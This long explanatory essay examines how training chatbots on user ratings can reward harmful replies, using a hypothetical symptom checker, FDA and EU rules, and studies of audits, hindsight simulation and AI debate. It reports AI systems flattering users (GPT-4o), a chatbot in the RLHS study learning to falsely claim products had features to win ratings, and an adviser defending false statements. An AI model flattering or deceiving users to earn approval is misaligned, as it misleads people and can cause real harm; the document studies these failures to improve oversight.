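Anthropic reports in *Disempowerment patterns*, its summary of the study, that users gave below-average ratings when their conversations showed signs that they had acted against their own values or adopted judgments that were not theirs. Some had sent messages drafted by Claude to relatives or romantic interests and immediately regretted it. But users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to be acting on them still gave above-average ratings.

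Both results are partly built into the method. The classifier identified harmful actions partly by users' expressions of regret, and people who say they regret something will naturally be less satisfied. It identified adopted beliefs by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which is praise. The useful finding is the difference between the two kinds of harm. A person can discover that a message to their sister was a mistake when she stops speaking to them, but someone who has come to believe a conspiracy theory may never discover that it is false. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction would help with the message, provided the user comes back to report the mistake, but it could reward the conspiracy theory for as long as the user believed it.

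Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, Anthropic's term for a reward model, that the company had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had the preference model choose among them. Giving it more replies to choose from barely changed how often it picked a disempowering one. The preference model therefore did not favour disempowering replies as strongly as raw ratings would suggest, but it did not make them much rarer either. The prompts were artificial, and the model that graded the replies was inconsistent, which could have hidden a real effect.

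### What public complaint caught

Users did notice GPT-4o's flattery, however, and their loud complaints led OpenAI to withdraw the update within days and thank them for speaking up. Thumbs-up data may have misled the company, but its users as a group did not, so one could conclude that it only needed to listen to them differently.

The people who complained could judge the chatbot's praise in ways that a rating doesn't record. A rating covers one reply or one conversation, and praise for a single business plan may look deserved. Once people had compared replies in public and seen the chatbot call one user after another a genius, they knew its praise was worthless. Some also tested it on purpose. The person who asked about the soggy cereal café already knew the idea was bad, and so could check the chatbot's praise.

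Public complaint also weighs opinions differently from an A/B test. Suppose 95 of every 100 users like a new version slightly better and 5 find it unbearable. In an A/B test that measures which version people prefer, the new version would win easily. In public, the 5 can explain what is wrong, and the other 95 can look again at replies they had enjoyed. One good explanation can then outweigh many clicks, as it should when most people have overlooked the same thing.

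However, users who complain loudly are not always right. Users also complained loudly that GPT-5 was cold, and they asked for some of the warmth back. By mid-October, Altman had announced that ChatGPT could act more like a friend again. A developer who simply followed the loudest complaints would have made the chatbot less flattering in April and more flattering in the autumn.

People also complain only if they notice a problem, and milder flattery attracted much less attention. OpenAI restored the March version as the default even though Altman counted it among the sycophantic ones. One of the company's first signs of trouble, also in March, had come from delighted users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. These users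 would presumably have given ChatGPT a thumbs-up. Their emails served as a warning only because somebody who didn't share their beliefs read them.

Ratings and public complaints would probably miss harmful replies that go only to a small group of satisfied users, such as the 2% of easily misled users in Williams and colleagues' experiment. Isolated factual errors are just as hard to catch. The reply about warfarin and ibuprofen contained no absurd compliment that someone might post online, and only the person who asked saw it.

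## When a mistake made while learning can cause serious harm

If that person takes the ibuprofen and starts to bleed, the harm happens before the developer can learn anything from it. If they take it and nothing happens, their thumbs-up makes the system more likely to give the same advice to the next person, who may bleed. Training on user feedback can therefore harm both the people who encounter the errors the system is supposed to learn from and those who later encounter errors that the feedback reinforced.

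Better feedback prevents only later harm. A complete record of who bled would let the developer teach the next version the right answer, but some people would have had to bleed to produce that record. Protecting people while the system learns requires other measures, most of which slow the learning.

Both problems arise with a symptom checker, an app that asks people about their symptoms and advises them to stay at home, see a doctor or go to hospital. The examples below use an invented one that handles 5,000 conversations a day.

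### Paying for knowledge in errors

A system that learns by trial has to try an action to find out how good it is. A news site that wants to know which of two headlines draws more readers shows each one to some of its visitors. Suppose 5% of visitors click on one headline and 4% on the other. The site has to show each headline to about 3,400 people before the expected gap in click rates is twice its standard error, and it loses about 34 clicks by showing the worse headline to that many people.

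Suppose a system compares two doses of a blood thinner the same way, and one dose causes serious bleeding in 1% of patients and the other in 2%. It needs about 1,200 patients on each dose, and about 12 more people have serious bleeding than if everyone had taken the safer one. The calculation is the same as for the news site, except that nobody can take back a dose, while the site can replace a bad headline within the hour.

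Bandit algorithms reduce the number of people given the worse option by moving people to the better one as evidence accumulates. But in 1985, Lai and Robbins proved that any method that does well whichever option turns out to be better must keep trying the worse one, and that the number of those trials grows with the logarithm of the total number of trials.

When medical researchers compare doses on people, the volunteers have consented, doctors monitor them, and an independent committee can stop the trial early. Chatbot users usually don't know when their conversations serve as a trial, which can happen even if the developer never planned an experiment. A language model's output is partly random, so two people with the same question can get different advice, and training on their ratings reinforces whichever advice they liked.

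### Outcomes that nobody sees

Even a developer who ignores ratings and waits for real outcomes sees only the outcomes of decisions someone took. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail. A court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the problem as a graduate student, while consulting for a company that made very small loans. The company was exploring whether machine learning could help it make better lending decisions and more of them. Repayment records showed who was right when loan officers had approved a loan that the software would have refused, but when they had refused a loan that the software would have approved, there was no repayment record to check.

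The developer of a symptom checker often doesn't hear about its dangerous mistakes, where it advises seriously ill people to stay at home. Suppose 10,000 people use it for a headache. It sends 1,000 to hospital, where doctors find something serious in 50. It advises the other 9,000 to stay at home, and 20 of them have something serious, but the developer hears about only 5.

| | In the developer's records | In reality |
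|---|---|---|
| Needless hospital visits | 950 | 950 |
| Serious illnesses missed | 5 | 20 |
| Cost, if one missed illness is as bad as 100 needless visits | 950 against 500 | 950 against 2,000 |

The records make needless visits look like the bigger problem, so training on them would make the app more reassuring. User ratings would probably have the same effect, since few people like spending a night in an emergency department for what turns out to be only a headache.

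According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, weighting the recorded cases to stand in for the missing ones often fails, even if the records contain all the relevant information about each case. If the app always advises healthy 25-year-olds with a headache to stay at home, and none of them goes to hospital, there is no recorded case like theirs to give extra weight to. The paper proposes filling some of the gaps with cases on which experts consistently agree. This is reasonable when the experts are right, but would copy any mistake they share.

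Lakkaraju and colleagues instead use disagreement among judges. Some judges release far more defendants than others, so the most lenient judges' records include outcomes for people whom stricter judges would have jailed. The researchers take the defendants a lenient judge released and remove those the software considers riskiest until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. They then compare how many of the remaining defendants failed to return to court with how many of the stricter judge's did. Nurses on medical phone lines also differ in how readily they send callers to hospital, so the records of the most cautious nurses could test a symptom checker in a similar way. The comparison is fair only if the nurses get similar callers, and it provides no information about callers whom even the most cautious nurse would keep at home.

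### How long a rare harm can stay hidden

Suppose the app's advice seriously injures someone once in every 10,000 conversations. The chance of at least one injury in n conversations is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the rate of injury. For this to reach 95%,

n = log(0.05) / log(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

which is about 30,000 conversations. If people report only 1% of injuries, the rate of reported injuries is one in a million, and the developer needs about 3 million conversations to have the same chance of hearing about even one. At 5,000 conversations a day, that is the difference between 6 days and 600.

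The same formula limits what a developer can conclude from an absence of injury reports. If only 1% of injuries lead to a report, the true rate of injury could still be as high as 1 in 100 conversations after 30,000 conversations without a report.

A single report of harm doesn't show that a new version is worse than the old one, because people with symptoms sometimes get worse whatever advice they follow. If the old version injures 1 person in 10,000 and the new version injures 2, the developer needs about 120,000 conversations with each before the expected difference in injury rates is twice its standard error. If only 1% of injuries are reported, the developer needs about 12 million conversations with each.

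The 1% is an assumption, since nobody has measured how often people report injuries caused by a chatbot's advice. The best comparison is with side effects of drugs, which doctors and others can report to national authorities. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had looked intensively for side effects and then counted how many had been reported. In the median study, 94% had gone unreported, and in the middle half of the studies the figure ranged from 82% to 98%.

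Under-reporting was only somewhat lower for serious adverse drug reactions. In five general practice studies, a median of 80% of more serious reactions went unreported, compared with 95% of all reactions. In five hospital studies, 95% of more serious reactions went unreported. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023) still describe under-reporting as a major limitation of voluntary systems in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*.

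If 6% of injuries led to a report, as in the median study, the app would need about 500,000 conversations instead of 3 million. I expect its users to report less often than that. A doctor knows which drug a patient took and has a form for reporting the reaction. Someone whose stroke got worse while they waited at home may not remember what the app advised, may not blame the app, and may be too ill to write to the developer.

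### Checks before a release

Suppose the developer has trained a new version and wants to know whether it is safe. The cheapest check uses conversations that the old version has already had. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls the system that produced the records the logging policy, μ, and the system under study the target policy, π. A standard estimate of the new version's average result is

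V = (1/n) Σ rᵢ π(aᵢ | hᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | hᵢ), summed over the n recorded conversations.

Here hᵢ is what the user told the app, aᵢ is the advice it gave, and rᵢ is a score for how things turned out. If the old version told 20% of people with certain symptoms to see a doctor that day, and the new version would tell 60%, each conversation in which the old version gave that advice counts three times.

This calculation can reveal a bad change before it reaches users, provided the old version sometimes gave the advice that the new one favours. It cannot evaluate advice that the old version never gave. It also requires records of whatever influenced both the advice and the outcome. This is easier with software than with loan officers, because the developer knows exactly what information the old version used. But users decide for themselves whether to go to hospital, and someone who is grey and sweating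 may go whatever the app advises, so the people with recorded outcomes are sicker than the rest. If rᵢ is a thumbs-up, the calculation predicts only how much people will like the new version.

D’Amour, explaining a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues, shows how much uncertainty the unseen outcomes leave when a developer compares a new system with the one that produced the records. In terms of the symptom checker, the gap between the best and worst possible results is

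(1 + ℓ) × P,

where P is the share of users whom the old version kept at home and the new one would send to hospital, and ℓ is the number of needless visits that are as bad as one missed illness. If P is 2% and ℓ is 100, the gap is 2.02 needless visits per user. Out of 10,000 users, the new version would send another 200 to hospital. If all of them were seriously ill, that would be worth 20,000 avoided visits, and if none were, it would add 200 needless ones. Both extremes are implausible, but the old records can't rule them out. A randomised comparison of two systems already in use would narrow the gap, since each reveals some outcomes that the other leaves unseen.

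The developer also needs a fixed set of test cases with known answers, and a rule that user approval can never excuse a failure on them. OpenAI had no such rule for sycophancy when it released its GPT-4o update despite its own testers' doubts, partly because of favourable A/B tests. For a symptom checker, the test cases might be descriptions of strokes, heart attacks and meningitis, written by doctors in the words that patients use.

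Fixed tests are good at catching updates that break something the previous version did correctly, but they are worse at catching rare mistakes. If the app passes all 300 emergency cases in a test, it could still miss up to 1% of similar emergencies, by the same rule of three as before. The tests also miss whatever the doctors did not think to include, and they become less useful over time because a developer who runs the same tests after every update gradually learns how to pass them.

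Next, the developer can run the new version silently on live conversations. Users see only the old version's replies, so the new version's mistakes can't harm them. This shows how the new version performs on current conversations rather than old test cases. Doctors can focus on conversations where the two versions disagree. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* lists silent running among the methods that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is considering for medical software, along with clinical studies and clinicians' review of responses.

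When a new version runs silently alongside the old one, nobody follows its advice, so the consequences of that advice remain unknown. The old version's replies also shape the rest of each conversation. If the old version asks about fever and the new one would have asked about a stiff neck, the new version never gets an answer to its question.

### Limiting the damage after release

Real people eventually have to use the new version, but a limited release gives it to a small share of them first. If a system has 35,000 weekly users and a fault injures 1 user in 1,000, a full release would injure about 35 people in a week, while a release to 1% of users would probably injure nobody.

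Releasing a new version to fewer users limits the harm it can do, but rare faults then take longer to find. A 1% release of the symptom checker produces 50 conversations a day. If users reported every injury, a fault that injured 1 user in 100 would very likely show up within a week, but one that injured 1 in 10,000 would take 600 days. If they reported only 1% of injuries, it would take more than 160 years. A limited release therefore catches common and obvious failures, but a developer who widens it after two weeks without reports has learned very little about rare ones. It also helps to choose first users who can recognise bad advice. Nurses could try the new version before patients do, though their experience won't show how a frightened patient reads it.

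Frequent updates make this harder, because each version collects fewer conversations before the next one replaces it. The figures below are for the symptom checker, with one injury per 10,000 conversations and the 6% reporting rate for drugs. The five-hour interval comes from Cursor, which can update its coding agent that often.

| Time between updates | Conversations per version | Chance of at least one injury | Chance of at least one report |
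|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 1,042 | 10% | 0.6% |
| 1 day | 5,000 | 39% | 3% |
| 1 week | 35,000 | 97% | 19% |
| 30 days | 150,000 | over 99.9% | 59% |

The table assumes that injuries appear immediately. If an injury is discovered only after 30 days and the developer updates the system every five hours, the developer will have produced 144 newer versions by then, and most of them may have inherited the fault. The developer can pool reports across versions that behave alike, but has to know that they do.

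Small losses can also add up. If each update is allowed to lower the share of emergencies that the app recognises by half a percentage point, twenty updates can lower it by ten points, even though each one passes its test. Comparing every version with the original as well as with its predecessor prevents this. Fast updating does let a developer correct a known mistake the same day, which is a reason for having a fast route for repairs and a slow one for changes learned from ratings.

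If software can act as well as advise, the developer can require a person to approve anything that can't be undone, such as sending a prescription to a pharmacy. This works when the approver has the knowledge and time to judge the action. But if one proposal in 1,000 is wrong, the approver sees hundreds of good ones between mistakes and may stop reading carefully. The developer also has to decide what counts as an action. Telling someone with a brain haemorrhage to stay at home and rest may cause irreversible harm, even though the software has only given advice.

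Finally, the developer should be able to restore the previous version, which means keeping it, deciding in advance what would trigger a return to it, and authorizing someone to restore it at any hour. Rollback stops further injuries from a new fault, but it doesn't help people who have already followed the faulty advice, and it doesn't work if the older version has the same fault. Conversations with the faulty version also stay in the logs with their thumbs-up ratings, and unless someone removes those conversations, the next round of training can bring the fault back.

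### Approved plans for change in the United States

The FDA normally requires a manufacturer to apply again before making a significant change to a medical device, so software that keeps learning would need repeated applications. In 2022, Congress therefore allowed predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes future changes in its first application and can then make them without applying again.

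Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a change control plan for a device that uses AI should describe each planned change, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce it, and assess the benefits and risks. The FDA issued the current version in August 2025, and its summary of that version lists the same main elements. The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. A manufacturer that departs from its plan may be selling an illegal device, and the FDA can seize the product or seek an injunction.

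The 2024 text covers changes that software makes automatically, which the FDA also calls continuous learning. The agency is willing to consider them but notes that they add complexity, and it suggests that manufacturers limit how much an automatic update can change. It recommends that a plan contain a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test, so a plan to "improve with use" would not qualify.

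The guidance includes several of the safeguards above as recommendations or questions. Test data should be separate from training data, usually come from different hospitals, and be hidden from the model's developers. The manufacturer should set the passing score in advance and compare each new version with both the original and the previous version. If a change fails and the manufacturer can't trace the failure to something outside the plan, it must not introduce the change. The FDA also asks whether there are criteria for rolling back a change, and whether the manufacturer will run past patients' data through the new model and tell them if their results differ in a way that matters.

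The FDA guidance calls for manufacturers to test against a reference standard, defined as the most suitable way to establish each patient's true condition. The guidance does not discuss user ratings, but a patient's thumbs-up would be very unlikely to meet that definition. The FDA also asks whether errors in the reference standard tend to coincide with the device's errors. This problem of shared error would affect any test in which users who had believed the app also judged whether it was right.

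The FDA's hypothetical examples show which changes a manufacturer can make under its plan and which need a new application. The manufacturer of software that raises an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable may retrain it to give fewer false alarms, as long as it still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original. The manufacturer of software that analyses pictures of skin lesions for primary care providers needs a new application to offer it directly to patients, because that introduces risks the plan did not address. A manufacturer also needs a new application if it retrains software that recommends ventilator settings as planned but has to use a different reference standard from the one it promised.

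These rules apply only to software that is legally a medical device. Congress excluded some software that supports health professionals, provided they can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. Mondaq's *Ringing In The New Year With Digital Health* (2026) reports that in January the FDA also relaxed enforcement for some tools that recommend a single diagnosis or treatment to a professional. The distinction makes sense if professionals do check the recommendations. A symptom checker for patients doesn't qualify for the exclusion because its users are not professionals. A general chatbot may fall outside the rules for another reason. The legal definition depends on a product's intended use, and the developer may not offer the chatbot for diagnosis, even if many people ask it about warfarin.

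In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, not a policy, on medical devices that use generative AI, with comments open until 19 October (FDA, 2026). According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering stricter expectations for devices whose output has more clinical importance and for devices that act more independently. It also raises the possibility that manufacturers should monitor the general-purpose model their product is built on. This matters because a symptom checker may be built on another company's chatbot model. If that company retrains the model on its own users' thumbs-ups, the symptom checker can change even though its manufacturer has done nothing.

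### Feedback loops under EU law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets more general rules. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be suitably accurate and robust throughout their use. Developers of such systems that keep learning after release must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. They must also take appropriate measures to address any of these "feedback loops", as the Act calls them.

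User ratings seem to fit this description, since grateful users' clicks on reassuring answers train the system to give more of them. But the wording best suits cases where the system's own output distorts its data, and it is less clear whether it covers a misconception users had before they opened the app. The article also doesn't define "appropriate" measures, whereas the FDA would expect to see the test and the passing score.

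The Act has a provision similar to an American change plan. A learning system doesn't need a new conformity assessment (the check that it meets the Act's requirements) for changes that its provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment.

None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. A symptom checker could fall under either date, depending on how it is used, because the Act's list includes emergency patient triage.

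### What a symptom checker may learn from ratings

Neither law specifies which parts of a symptom checker a developer may train on user ratings. The division below would be consistent with both laws and is based on what users can judge.

| Part of the app | May ratings change it? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Tone, length and layout | Yes, if the new version passes the fixed tests | The product team |
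| Wording of questions and urgent advice | Ratings can suggest a change, which the developer then tests on laypeople | The product team and clinicians |
| Which symptoms lead to which advice | No, only verified outcomes and clinical review | The manufacturer's clinicians, within the authorised plan |
| New groups of patients or new kinds of treatment advice | No | The regulator, after a new application |

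A single language model may control both the advice and its phrasing, so training it on user ratings can also change the advice. For example, training Meta's chatbot on heart reactions changed more than its tone. A developer can reduce the risk by having one component choose the advice and a separate one phrase it, and training only the second on ratings.

Phrasing can still be dangerous. Suppose users dislike "Go to the emergency department now" and prefer "It would be a good idea to get this checked soon". The first component has correctly classified the case as an emergency, so a test that checks only the classification will pass the gentler version, even though some people who read it will wait until morning. The FDA asks in its guidance whether a stored set of cases is enough to test a change or whether users need to try the device. Users need to try it in this case, and the developer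 should measure when they would leave for hospital instead of how much they like the sentence.

Complaints should be handled differently from praise. If a user writes that a medical app advised them to stay at home and they turned out to have appendicitis, a clinician should read the message that day, check what happened, and have the power to restore the previous version. The complaint should not go straight into training, because the user may have misremembered the advice or left out the symptom that mattered.

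Somebody also has to choose ℓ, the number of needless hospital visits worth accepting to avoid one missed illness, because no record of outcomes contains it. Patients should have a say, because they undergo the needless visits and suffer the missed illnesses. But a few dozen patients who have seen the figures could give a better answer than a million people who have just been told they can stay at home.

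## Signals that supply what the user does not know

Patients who have seen the figures can give a better answer because they have learned something they did not know. A developer can improve ratings similarly, by informing users before they react or by finding out later what they could not have known. The easiest remedy is for the developer to accept that users lack the information and stop their ratings from changing anything that depends on it.

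### Limiting what ratings can change

A developer who takes this approach uses ratings to learn about tone, length and layout, and ignores them on everything else. The thumbs-up for the warfarin reply would count in favour of its kindness but not of its claim about ibuprofen. This keeps the user's mistake out of the next version, but it adds no information about warfarin, so the next version will be just as wrong on that subject as the current one.

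Kongsilp recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result, and abstaining when the reaction is unclear. Kongsilp's software for reading user reactions abstained on sarcasm and vague thanks, but it had no information about what customers could check, so it accepted sincere thanks from people whose bookings had not changed. To avoid this, software has to assess both the question and the person asking. The question may suggest that a spreadsheet formula is checkable and a drug interaction is not, but it seldom shows whether the user is a pharmacist. Mistaking a pharmacist for a layperson loses one good rating, while the opposite mistake can reinforce a dangerous error, so it makes sense to abstain when in doubt.

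Separating style from substance is harder, because a single click usually rates both. A developer can hold the substance fixed by having a model rephrase one answer in a warm version and a plain one, then asking users which they prefer. If both versions make the same claims, the preference can only be about style. Some evidence suggests that warmth can vary independently of substance. When Cheng and colleagues varied a reply's warmth separately from its verdict on a personal conflict, the warmth did not significantly affect how far people felt they were in the right.

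Other features of style carry meaning, as the wording of urgent advice does in a symptom checker. For example, a reply may be shorter because it leaves out a warning. A second model could list the claims in each version of a reply, along with how certain they sound, and discard pairs of versions whose lists differ. This would catch a missing warning more reliably than one moved from the top of a long reply to the bottom, because the move changes no claim even though fewer people will read the warning.

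Training a model to prefer cheerful wording can change its answers about drugs, even if the preference concerns only wording. Training on heart reactions at Meta likewise affected more than tone. Those hearts were reactions to whole responses, so training on pairs that differ only in style should do less damage. A developer would still need to test the model's factual accuracy afterward.

### Waiting for the consequences

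Users who can't judge an answer when they receive it may be able to judge it after seeing its consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that people who rate advice immediately are rating their own prediction of how it will turn out. A chatbot can therefore earn a better rating by making them more optimistic. Waiting for real consequences is slow and may expose people to harm, so the researchers simulate the consequences instead. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a language model predicts what the user would do next and what would happen, and the evaluator sees this prediction before giving a rating.

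The main test is set in an invented online shop. A chatbot helps a customer choose among three products and can see eight features of each that the customer cannot. The customer has one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and in some cases also wants the lowest price. Buying a product that lacks the required feature scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so someone who pays $1,860 when the cheapest suitable television costs $1,438 scores 0.77.

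Llama 3.1 70B, a large language model, played the customers and the evaluators. The evaluators compared conversations with two shops and chose the better service. Liang and colleagues trained some chatbots on 10,000 choices made before the customer learned whether the purchase met the requirement, and others on 10,000 made afterward.

A chatbot based on Llama 2 and trained by reinforcement learning on immediate feedback reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' purchases scored −0.71. It had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When the training used feedback given after the simulated outcome, satisfaction was 0.41, but purchases scored 0.18.

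The researchers then had 200 people shop with chatbots based on a newer model, Llama 3, with half of them using each version.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the item | 64% | 23% |

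An A/B test that used only immediate ratings would have found no real difference between these chatbots, although one of them regularly misled its customers. The participants were not spending their own money and read prewritten replies, so the figures may not apply to a real shop. The AI evaluator seems to have been a reasonable substitute for people here, since it preferred the same shop as most of 30 human participants in each of ten scenarios. With only ten scenarios, its true rate of agreement could be as low as 74%.

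The simulation works because the model that simulates the outcome doesn't rely on what the chatbot told the customer, so a false claim about a television doesn't improve the simulated television. Purchases still scored 0.12 when the chatbot's own, much smaller model did the simulating.

This removes a reason to mislead people, but it doesn't supply knowledge that the simulating model lacks. In the shop, a table supplied every product's true features. But if the model that simulates the person with the sore back also wrongly treats warfarin and ibuprofen as safe together, the simulated patient will recover and the evaluator will approve the advice.

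Kongsilp proposes learning from real consequences, such as returned items and cancelled bookings, which can reveal mistakes that the user could not see at the time. They also avoid the confusion caused by politeness, since a customer may thank the chatbot and still buy nothing. Kongsilp has not tested whether learning this way would keep a model stable over long periods, and warns that behaviour is also a biased signal.

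Suppose a shop sells 1,000 televisions and its chatbot has misdescribed 100 of them. Customers return 40% of those, and 5% of the others for unrelated reasons. The chatbot therefore caused 40 returns, and the other 45 had other causes. A return raises the probability of a misdescription from 10% to 47%, so it is useful evidence but a poor reason to penalize a particular reply. Keeping a television is even weaker evidence, because 60 of the 915 that customers keep were misdescribed. Returns are better for comparing two versions of a chatbot, if customers' other reasons for returning things stay much the same.

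Users never see some consequences. In Liang and colleagues' human study, participants who bought nothing received no further information. If the chatbot had falsely told them that no television in the shop had 8K resolution, their later rating would have been as uninformed as their first.

Customers can also buy a product without discovering the chatbot's mistake. In one example from Liang and colleagues, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with simulated outcomes mentioned only a $950 model, although a suitable one cost $770. The customer bought the $950 model and would have learned only that it had the right racks. The researchers also tested a version in which the evaluator sees the full information, but real customers seldom find out about products nobody showed them.

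A developer should not count missing outcomes as successes or assume that they resemble the known ones. Suppose a chatbot advises 1,000 people on appealing parking fines, and 300 report the result, 240 of whom won. The success rate among those who reported is 80%, but the rate among all 1,000 could be from 24% to 94%. Contacting a random 100 of the users who didn't report would narrow that range greatly, provided most of them answered.

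A developer can't learn whether a supplement protects the heart by following up with users, even if it contacts every one of them ten years later. Only a trial that compares similar groups can show this, so the developer needs someone who can check the chatbot's advice against such trials.

### Auditing a random sample

Experts can't check every answer, but they can check a random sample, and the developer can use their verdicts to correct the average user rating. Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for combining many cheap predictions with a few reliable labels. For this purpose, a user's approval is a prediction that the answer is correct. Let f be 1 if the user approved of an answer and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if not. Then

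estimated accuracy = (average of f over all answers) + (average of Y − f over the audited answers).

Suppose users approve 90% of 100,000 answers. Experts audit 500 at random and find that 70 approved answers were wrong and 10 rejected answers were right. The correction is (10 − 70)/500, or −12 percentage points, so the estimated accuracy is 78%.

The margin of error depends on how much Y − f varies. It is −1 for 14% of the audited answers, 1 for 2% and 0 for the rest, which gives a variance of 0.16 − 0.12² = 0.1456. The 95% margin is therefore 1.96 × √(0.1456/500), or 3.3 points. (The uncertainty in the average of 100,000 ratings is too small to matter.)

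The developer could also have ignored the ratings and used only the audited answers. If users had approved of 450 of the 500 audited answers, in line with the overall rate, 390 would have been correct. That also gives 78%, with a margin of 3.6 points. Without the ratings, the experts would have had to check about 590 answers to reduce the margin to 3.3 points, so all 100,000 ratings save them only about 90 checks.

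Ratings add more when users can check the answers. Suppose users approve of 80% of answers to questions about spreadsheets, and an audit of 500 answers finds 15 approved answers that were wrong and 5 rejected ones that were right. The estimated share of correct answers is again 78%, but the margin of error is only 1.7 points. An audit without the ratings would need nearly 2,200 answers to reach that margin.

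When users cannot check answers, adding their ratings to an audit can make the accuracy estimate worse. If a chatbot's accuracy and approval rates matched those in Shekar and colleagues' medical experiment, an audit of 500 answers would have a margin of error of 4.4 percentage points alone and 4.7 when combined with the ratings in this way. A developer can therefore use an audit to find out how useful its ratings are for each kind of question.

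Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on several real tasks. In all of them, treating the predictions as true produced a range that missed the correct value. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) confirms that the method's margins of error are reliable and finds that an earlier correction method needed very strong assumptions to work.

The audit has to be random. If experts look only at answers that users complained about, they will miss the 70 wrong answers that users liked. The sample must also include answers that nobody rated. Suppose the 100,000 ratings came from 10 million answers. An audit of only the rated answers would exclude 99% of the chatbot's output, and people may rate answers more often when they are pleased, or on topics where the chatbot does well. Because the unrated answers are most of the output and have no ratings to combine with the audit, the estimate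 for the whole product will depend almost entirely on what the experts find in them.

A developer can still audit a larger share of conversations on dangerous topics than on others, as long as it gives answers that were more likely to be selected less weight in the average. This weighting is easier than correcting for users who don't respond, because the developer chose the selection rates and knows them exactly.

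An audit estimates average accuracy but doesn't identify errors outside the sample. If a developer divides 500 audited answers equally among 20 topics, each topic has only 25, and the margin of error grows to about 15 points. If the developer compares two versions of the chatbot using a separate audit of 500 answers for each, the margin for the difference is nearly 5 points, so a new version could be two points less accurate without the audits revealing it. Experts can also correct the wrong answers they find, which gives the developer reliable training examples, but at 78% accuracy an audit of 500 answers yields only 110.

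The audit mainly requires experts' time. At ten minutes per answer, reviewing 500 answers takes about 83 hours, and some answers need a second opinion. Experts should not see the users' ratings, which might influence them. But if most pharmacists rely on the same outdated guidance, the audit will reproduce their mistake.

### Helping people judge

Developers can also give people better information before they rate an answer. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested several kinds of help with fact-checking at Google DeepMind. They had ordinary paid raters check 1,918 sentences from realistic replies by Gemini, Google's language model, and compared the verdicts with high-quality human labels. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, a majority vote 80.6%, and an AI fact-checker with a search engine 87.7%.

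The fact-checker assessed each sentence 50 times, and the share of assessments that agreed measured its confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was lowest, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote of human raters. Leaving these sentences to people and the others to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then showed raters different parts of the fact-checker's work. Raters relied too heavily on its verdicts, explanations and confidence scores, but not on its search results and quoted evidence. When raters saw only the search results and quoted evidence, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy, which implies that the raters were right about roughly 85% of the difficult sentences.

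The evidence eventually stopped helping the raters because they improved with practice. By then, the kinds of help that pushed them towards a verdict made them less accurate. A developer who tested such a tool for a week could therefore be wrong about its effect after a year.

Most chatbot users never get that much practice, so quoted evidence might keep helping them. A chatbot could show the person with the sore back the interactions section of the warfarin leaflet before asking for a rating. A second model's opinion that the reply was correct would take less effort to read, but it would also be easier to accept when it was wrong.

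In AI debate, two models defend opposing answers and a person decides which is right. If each model exposes the other's mistakes, the person may be able to judge questions they couldn't have answered alone. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* with people who were not experts on the topics, which included nuclear fusion and laboratory-grown embryo models.

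Each participant chose between a true statement and a plausible false one, and reported their confidence from 0 to 100. Some participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns each of up to 100 words. Others questioned a single AI adviser, also Claude Opus 4.5, instructed to defend one of the statements whether or not it was true. Everyone then chose again.

| | Debate (92 people) | One adviser (80 people) |
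|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| People who switched from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| People who switched from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Average confidence | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

The single adviser misled slightly more people than it corrected, and made them considerably more confident. Ordinary chatbot users are in a similar position, since they hear one side from a system that defends its own answer. A real chatbot isn't instructed to defend falsehoods half the time, so it would mislead fewer people, but its users would find it just as hard to notice when it did.

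The debate result is encouraging but modest. After reading the debate, people chose the wrong statement 42% of the time, and the difference in final accuracy between the two groups could be due to chance. Two other groups read the same kind of debate before discussing it, and their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points, but neither increase was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The topics also had clear answers, whereas many questions about health or law depend on details that the user may have left out.

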